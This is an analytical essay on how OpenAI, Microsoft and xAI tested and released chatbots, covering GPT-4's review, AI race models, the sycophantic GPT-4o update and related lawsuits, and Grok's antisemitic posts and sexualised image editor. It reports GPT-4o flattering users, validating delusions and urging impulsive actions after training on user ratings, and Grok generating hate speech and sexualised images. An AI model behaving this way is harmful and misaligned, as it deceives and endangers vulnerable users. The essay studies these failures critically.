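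OpenAI released GPT-4 half a year after training it, but individual experts did not necessarily test it for that long. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studied whether GPT-4 might raise the risk of unintended wars, spent about ten hours on it, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Half a year was still a long wait by later standards, since OpenAI shortened its test periods considerably over the next two years.

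OpenAI's wait to release GPT-4 was only partial, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had run on the model since its February launch, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly because of the risk of inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*.

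Microsoft says that it and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, that reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. It lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. But *The New Yorker*, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had bypassed the board in a 2022 trial in India that gave users GPT-4 without their knowledge. OpenAI had advised against the trial, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If the magazine's account is right, members of the public used GPT-4 several months before OpenAI had finished preparing it, and the board failed its first serious test because it did not stop Microsoft from releasing a model as a trial.

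### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has defended early release as a safety method since soon after ChatGPT's launch. Its argument assumes that AI improves gradually, rather than reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, compares the two cases. If a jump is coming, developers can only practice for it, and should treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it handled GPT-2 this way. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, the best way to prepare for the next one is to gain experience with the current one. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test", because people judged it according to whether they expected gradual or sudden progress.

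Real use reveals faults and forms of misuse that laboratory tests miss. If each of the 50 experts had spent as long on GPT-4 as Kahn did, they would have tested it for about 500 hours in total. A million users who try a chatbot for one minute each use it for nearly 17,000 hours, and they bring purposes and tricks that no test team would think of. Altman went further in November 2026, arguing that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report.

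Gradual release also gives other people time to adapt. Schools, employers and legislators learn more from using a chatbot than from reading a forecast, and can change their rules while the stakes are still fairly low. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society needs time to "contend with each successive level of AI capability". A company that kept several generations of models secret would eventually confront the public with all the changes at once. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) warned against having only "one shot to get it right".

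OpenAI does not present this as a complete safety plan. Altman's 2026 statement says the company also needs technical work to make its systems safe, and the 2025 statement says some models may be so risky that only trusted users should have them. In October 2026 he said the world has to accept some "bad things" from AI in return for its benefits, but not "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). That is a sensible limit, and most of ChatGPT's early faults were far from catastrophic.

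Even below that boundary, learning from past models has a weakness. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi argues that precautions that worked for one model may fail for the next, and that when abilities grow exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm will respond too late. A dangerous skill can also improve suddenly while general ability improves gradually.

OpenAI's use of GPT-2 as a cautionary tale has also drawn criticism. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting GPT-2's history "in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early form of iterative deployment. Altman came closer to this view in 2026, when he still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

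### The objection that each release speeds up rivals

Iterative deployment is meant to give society time to adapt, but a successful release can shorten that time by making competitors hurry. That winter's events are good evidence of this. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google went from explaining why it was waiting to opening Bard despite objections from its own staff. Anthropic also began to deploy Claude. Microsoft's plans for Bing are weaker evidence because its trial in India began before ChatGPT came out.

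Three months after the launch, OpenAI acknowledged the risk in principle in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not specify what evidence would show this. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman counted iterative deployment among the company's best decisions and noted that it had become "the industry standard". That is true, but rivals may have copied it because they could not risk staying out of the market.

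The best reply to the charge that ChatGPT created the competition is that the race was going to start anyway. Google and Anthropic already had comparable systems, and Amodei recalled that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. If all of them had waited, somebody would later have released a stronger model to a public that had never used one. This reply is fair, but it is less convincing about timing. In December 2022 Google intended to wait, and a few more months might have given it time to deal with Bard's errors.

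OpenAI also proposes cooperation. Its charter has a clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls on leading laboratories to share safety research and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) go further. They describe the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape" and want an international organisation that could slow development when needed. These proposals address the right problem, but they imply that iterative deployment does not solve it, since a company can adopt a release policy alone but needs its rivals' agreement to slow a race.

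### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), nine years before ChatGPT. They wanted to know how careful a team would be if caution could make it lose the race.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

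A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It runs from 0, for a team that does not care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

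In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities and have enmity 1. Team A has capability 0.9 and Team B has 0.3, so A's lead is 0.6. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.1. B would then choose a safety level just below 0.4 and win, because even a 40 percent chance of success is better than losing. So A reduces its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3. B can now match A only by dropping every precaution, which would mean certain disaster and gain it nothing, so A wins with a 40 percent risk of disaster.

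Now suppose B has capability 0.7, so that A's lead shrinks to 0.2. If A stayed at safety 0.6, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4. A has to lower its safety to 0.2 before B has nothing to gain, which raises the risk of disaster to 80 percent even though A is exactly as capable as before.

The general formula follows from B's choice. Call the lead Δ and A's safety *s*. To win, B needs a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). B has no reason to undercut A as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. A therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. This is the formula in the paper, and it gives:

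| A's lead | Safety at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.4 | 60% |

Halving the enmity helps a great deal, because B then minds losing less and is less willing to gamble.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, and compared races in which the teams know more or less about each other. With enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these risks:

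| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, though Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. They were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. Teams that know nothing have an equal chance of winning and gain too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile. If they can see that the race is close, the leader has to take risks to stay ahead.

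### How well the model fits 2022 and 2023

Google and Microsoft were both under pressure to trade safety for speed. Google launched a chatbot that its own testers distrusted, and Microsoft launched one with a fault that users had already reported. Nadella's remark about making Google dance suggests considerable hostility, at least in business. Competition affected Google's decision to launch more than the technology's ability did, since LaMDA did not suddenly become more reliable between December and March.

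The model's winner-takes-all assumption does not fit ChatGPT's launch, which did not end the race or prove disastrous for OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic, which let OpenAI go first, was about to list its shares in November 2026. A company that knows it can catch up later has less reason to cut corners on safety than a team in the model.

The failures also hurt some companies more than others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. But Alphabet's shareholders lost money over the Bard mistake and Bing's replies upset Microsoft's users, while their competitors lost nothing. That gave each company a private reason to be careful, which the model leaves out. Anthropic later based its idea of a "race to the top" partly on such incentives. On the other hand, a company that bears all the consequences of its own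 mistake can also repair it, as Microsoft did with the turn limit, whereas a team in the model chooses its safety level only once.

The model also doesn't account for the unexpected demand for ChatGPT in 2022. Rivals learned more from the launch about how many people wanted a chatbot than about OpenAI's technical ability. In the model's terms, the prize grew, and teams that had seemed content to wait found that they had more to lose by falling behind.

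*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, which was Google's position after ChatGPT. Its theoretical analysis compares players who always develop safely with players who never do. If the maximum risk from unsafe development is below about 52 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to develop unsafely. Above about 92 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to develop safely. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The percentages depend on the game's payoffs, but the middle range suggests why trust between companies could matter.

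*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, instead of making a single choice. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms favour slowing down together. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as a firm developing at full speed.

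In a race that lasts for years, secrecy may also have the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found in a one-off race, where a team that cannot see its rival has no particular lead to defend. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. A company that has agreed to slow down needs to see whether the other has done the same. Altman described this problem in November 2026, when an interviewer asked him whether Anthropic's approach was safe. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that he said he did not know, and that he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called a race "in the fog of war" a bad thing and said that it was a time for more caution.

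## GPT-4o: short testing and an update that was withdrawn

OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4 for release. It completed its catastrophic risk tests for GPT-4o, which replaced GPT-4 as ChatGPT's main model, in one week. A year later, it released an update to GPT-4o that had done well on almost every check, but withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their mistakes.

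### One week of tests

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people told *The Washington Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. Staff received invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass.

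OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", but accepted that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week was enough. His team had held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

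The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's favour, since it allowed the company to keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan only helped with problems that somebody recognised within the week. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, had been warned that it would have little time to analyse them. If a puzzling result had needed a second week of work, OpenAI would already have released the model.

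Other testing lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions of the model from early March until late June 2024. They started two months before the launch and were still working six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have been on the features that OpenAI had held back.

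Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in the week of the launch, a few days after the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left. The two had led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

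Leike was describing several years, so his statement does not show whether GPT-4o's tests were adequate, but it makes the compressed week of testing seem less like an accident. The preparedness team's representative said his colleagues told each other afterwards, "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

### From months to days

Eleven months later, the *Financial Times* reported that testing time had shrunk. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They were testing o3, which was better than GPT-4 at reasoning and potentially more useful to someone planning an attack. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety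 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Automated tests do save time, since a program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight and a company can reuse one model's tests on the next. But they don't help much with faults that nobody has thought to test for, and people still need time to interpret surprising results.

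OpenAI had also not kept up its slowest tests. It had committed to retraining models for dangerous tasks, to see what a determined attacker might get out of them, but the *Financial Times* found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. For example, the safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a retrained GPT-4o and none for anything newer. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss that summer showed that skipping this step can make a model look safer than it is.

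A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. The company answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. When the website Obsolete asked about the shorter test periods, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework. Two weeks after the *Financial Times* published its report on 10 April 2025, OpenAI found that several small changes could alter a model substantially.

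### How user ratings entered the training

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that researchers call a model sycophantic when it pursues people's approval instead of giving them better answers. The update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and more detailed of OpenAI's two post-mortems, says that besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

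OpenAI had already made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

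The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and the other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a man tells ChatGPT he is leaving a secure job to trade shares after one good month. A candid answer would warn him of the risk, while a flattering one would praise his courage. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the scores in this example are invented.

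| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the other signals | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score from user ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Raising the weight on ratings from 25 to 50 percent makes the same training favour flattery over the candid answer, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good. The switch happens at 37.5 percent.

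The example can also explain why OpenAI's engineers saw no problem when they tested each change separately. The update was also meant to make better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and of fresher data. Suppose ratings count for 25 percent, so the candid answer leads by 0.10, and each of these two changes moves the scores 0.06 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. OpenAI's early assessment was similar: each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have tipped the balance. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

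### Why the launch went ahead

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

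OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

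That verdict is easier to reach in hindsight. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about nearly every update, a company that always listened to them would rarely release anything. But this update changed the default model for a very large number of users, and waiting another week to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm.

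### A harm that users like

The limited trials described earlier can miss a fault because it is rare, but the A/B test failed for a different reason. Sycophancy was common enough for people to notice it within a weekend. The small group in the trial must have encountered it too, but they rated it as an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because adding users reduces the effect of chance on the result without changing what the buttons measure.

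A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when they read it, whereas a completed purchase in an online shop usually means the customer got what they came for. The man who leaves his job may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and lose his savings six months later, and nothing in OpenAI's data would connect the two. Usage data can mislead in the same way, because someone who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot opens it more often. The expert testers had an advantage because they were judging the model's behaviour and had no plan of their own for it to praise.

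The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, recognised part of this. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer, but not when they stay happy with one that harms them, as someone with a growing delusion might. The post also promised users a choice of personalities, which lets anyone who prefers flattery ask for it. The developer Simon Willison found this first account "relatively thin", but later compared the second post-mortem to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

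### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched the early data and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users had been sharing screenshots of the fawning replies. Late on Sunday, the company removed much of the fawning by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. People therefore used the new version for about three days before the first fix, and some may have had it for five.

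Fast iteration worked well in those five days. Users found a problem in a weekend that OpenAI's staff had missed in weeks of work, and OpenAI acted on their complaints, unlike Microsoft when its testers in India complained about Bing. OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran GPT-4o on its own servers. It also explained the failure in detail within a week, so other developers could learn from it.

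The method did badly at limiting how many people encountered the fault. OpenAI expanded the update from a small trial to all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in about a day. If the flattery had led only one in 100,000 of them to do something dangerous, that would have been up to 5,000 people. OpenAI did not estimate the actual harm in its post-mortems. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who found ChatGPT suddenly praising all their ideas had no way of knowing that the model had changed.

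The rollback restored a version of GPT-4o whose sycophancy OpenAI had already been discussing. The public noticed the April update because the change was sudden. People might never protest in the same way if a model became slightly more flattering with each release.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as a possible reason to block a launch. If necessary, it would block one on testers' judgement alone, even when an A/B test looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

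The promise to block a launch even when its metrics are good is the most useful of these, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because OpenAI set no level of sycophancy that would stop a release and did not say how many testers would have to object.

OpenAI's later measurements suggest some progress. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts written to provoke them. OpenAI ran this test itself, and results on such prompts do not measure how often a model flatters people in ordinary conversation.

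OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to the model, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. People missed the model for various reasons, including its warmth and its style in creative writing, so the protests don't prove that they wanted flattery. The reaction still shows why a company might hesitate to remove a model, since some of the customers most attached to it may also be the most dependent on it.

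### The lawsuits

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Courthouse News, they allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to encouraging his most self-destructive thoughts, and that it was "functioning exactly as designed". Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that in November the company told the court that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions.

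Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. These suits make the most direct accusation about testing, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press story. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

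In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). If that is right, the user's ratings could not have revealed the danger to her.

Neither the Raine case nor the Adams case arose from the withdrawn update. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before its release, and Soelberg killed his mother more than three months after the rollback. The families are suing over how ChatGPT normally behaved, so the quick reversal in April does little to address their claims.

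Public evidence supports some of the allegations about testing. *The Washington Post* established that OpenAI rushed its tests in May 2024, but those tests concerned catastrophic risks and would not have measured flattery even if they had run longer. OpenAI's second post-mortem helps the plaintiffs more, because it confirms that the company knew of the risk of flattery before April 2025 and had no launch test for it. The post-mortem also describes testers' unease, but this was about the April update and is not evidence of warnings before the original launch. The families must also show that ChatGPT contributed to each death or injury, which is difficult when a person may have had many other troubles.

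A San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 of the suits (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The request to coordinate discussed eight of the cases, five of which were wrongful death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A federal judge has also allowed a separate suit over the Connecticut killing to go ahead alongside the one in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

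State governments have since sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing and of using sycophancy to keep people engaged. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on 1 December, and the litigation could last for years.

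## Grok: releasing first and correcting afterwards

Elon Musk's company xAI has relied on correcting problems after release even more than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It connected its chatbot, Grok, to Musk's social network X, where anyone can tag Grok's account and get a public reply. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Fast releases and few refusals

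xAI launched the first Grok in November 2023, a few months after the company's own debut, and called it a very early test version. Grok 2 followed in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and Grok 4.1 in November. Other leading developers released models about as often in 2025. xAI differed mainly in how little it published about safety, since it launched both Grok 3 and Grok 4 without a system card.

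xAI advertised Grok's "rebellious streak", promised answers to questions that other systems reject, and pitched it as an alternative to "woke AI" such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025). Musk has defended this permissiveness by arguing that training a model to avoid offence teaches it to lie. He has a point about refusals, which can leave people without help they need. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose, for example, usually has a good reason. But this is an argument about where to set a chatbot's limits, and a company can test a permissive chatbot before release as thoroughly as a cautious one.

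xAI had few people to do that testing. The team responsible for preventing major harms reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, writes Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok had already embarrassed xAI in May 2025, when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them more strictly and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

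On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that holiday weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI traced the failure to a software update that it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that the update accidentally brought back a set of discarded instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. These instructions told Grok to match the tone of a post, keep its reply engaging and not worry about offending people. If someone wrote a hateful post and tagged Grok, the chatbot was therefore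 likely to answer in kind. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July he blamed the underlying model, although xAI had said the model was not the cause. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek thinks both Grok's instructions and the material it draws on probably contributed.

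These accounts may all be partly right, because an instruction to match a user's tone does the most damage in a model that has learned to write fluent hate speech. But they call for very different repairs. xAI could delete a few lines of code within hours, while a new foundation model takes months to train.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI's first statement credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it find and fix such problems quickly. The claim has some merit, because Grok made its mistakes in public, where anyone could see them, whereas a fault in private conversations may go unnoticed for months. Sixteen hours also compares well with the three days OpenAI took to make its first repair to the flattering GPT-4o. But the fault was so common that xAI would probably have caught it by running the updated system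 on a few hundred old posts, including some hostile ones, before release. The monitoring team xAI promised in May, if it existed by then, did not stop the posts for most of a day.

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, little more than a day after it had disabled the chatbot's replies. The earlier incident affected the new model almost at once. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI acknowledged the problem on 15 July and changed the prompt again. It had been able to withdraw the faulty update, but not the screenshots and news stories that the update had produced.

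### Rivals object to the missing safety report

Researchers at competing companies publicly criticised the Grok 4 launch, which is unusual. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and objected to the lack of a system card. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless. He accepted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the results.

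Both men worked for xAI's rivals, as Barak pointed out. Google had also been weeks late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. Still, anyone could check that xAI had published no report on Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not judge those tests because xAI had not released the results.

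xAI published a model card, its version of a system card, on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. It issued a new version of its Risk Management Framework the same day, having missed its own May deadline for replacing a draft from February. The framework sets some numerical limits, which makes it easier to check than a general promise, but they can be lenient. One limit allows xAI to deploy a model that lies in just under half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The framework mainly addresses malicious use, such as help with weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Grok's next big failure came from a photo editor.

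### The image editor

xAI had offered an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the summer of 2025. In late December it let people on X alter pictures by giving Grok a short instruction. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explains why it mattered that the editor was part of the network. A stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, turn it into a sexualised picture and circulate the result in the same place. Thousands of people were soon asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children.

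The most detailed estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH, using AI-assisted classification, judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65 percent) to be sexualised and 101 to be sexualised images of children. These figures imply totals of about 3 million and about 23,000 respectively.

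The figure for children depends on only 101 images, so chance alone could move it to anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image affects the 3 million figure much more than chance does. The CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not look at the original photos or prompts or determine whether anyone had consented, so some of the images may show people who asked for the picture themselves, or people who do not exist. *The New York Times* arrived at a lower number, at least 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women and covered nine days instead of eleven. Even if most of these images were harmless, hundreds of thousands of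 harmful ones would remain.

### Sixteen days in January

X restricted the editor in two steps. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the dates. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* gives the peak in requests, quoting an analysis by the firm Peryton Intelligence.

| Date | Event | Days since launch |
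|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The editor launches on X | 0 |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak at 199,612 | 4 |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying users | 11 |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users | 16 |

The first restriction reduced the number of people who could make such images, but users could still pay for the ability. The second covered X, but the separate Grok app reportedly still produced images that undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

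X took 16 days to correct Grok's image editor, although the images were just as public as the antisemitic posts, a problem xAI had corrected in 16 hours in July. According to the CCDH's figures, Grok made a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. If X had switched the editor off after 16 hours, Grok would have made about 1,400 of these images at that rate, instead of 23,000.

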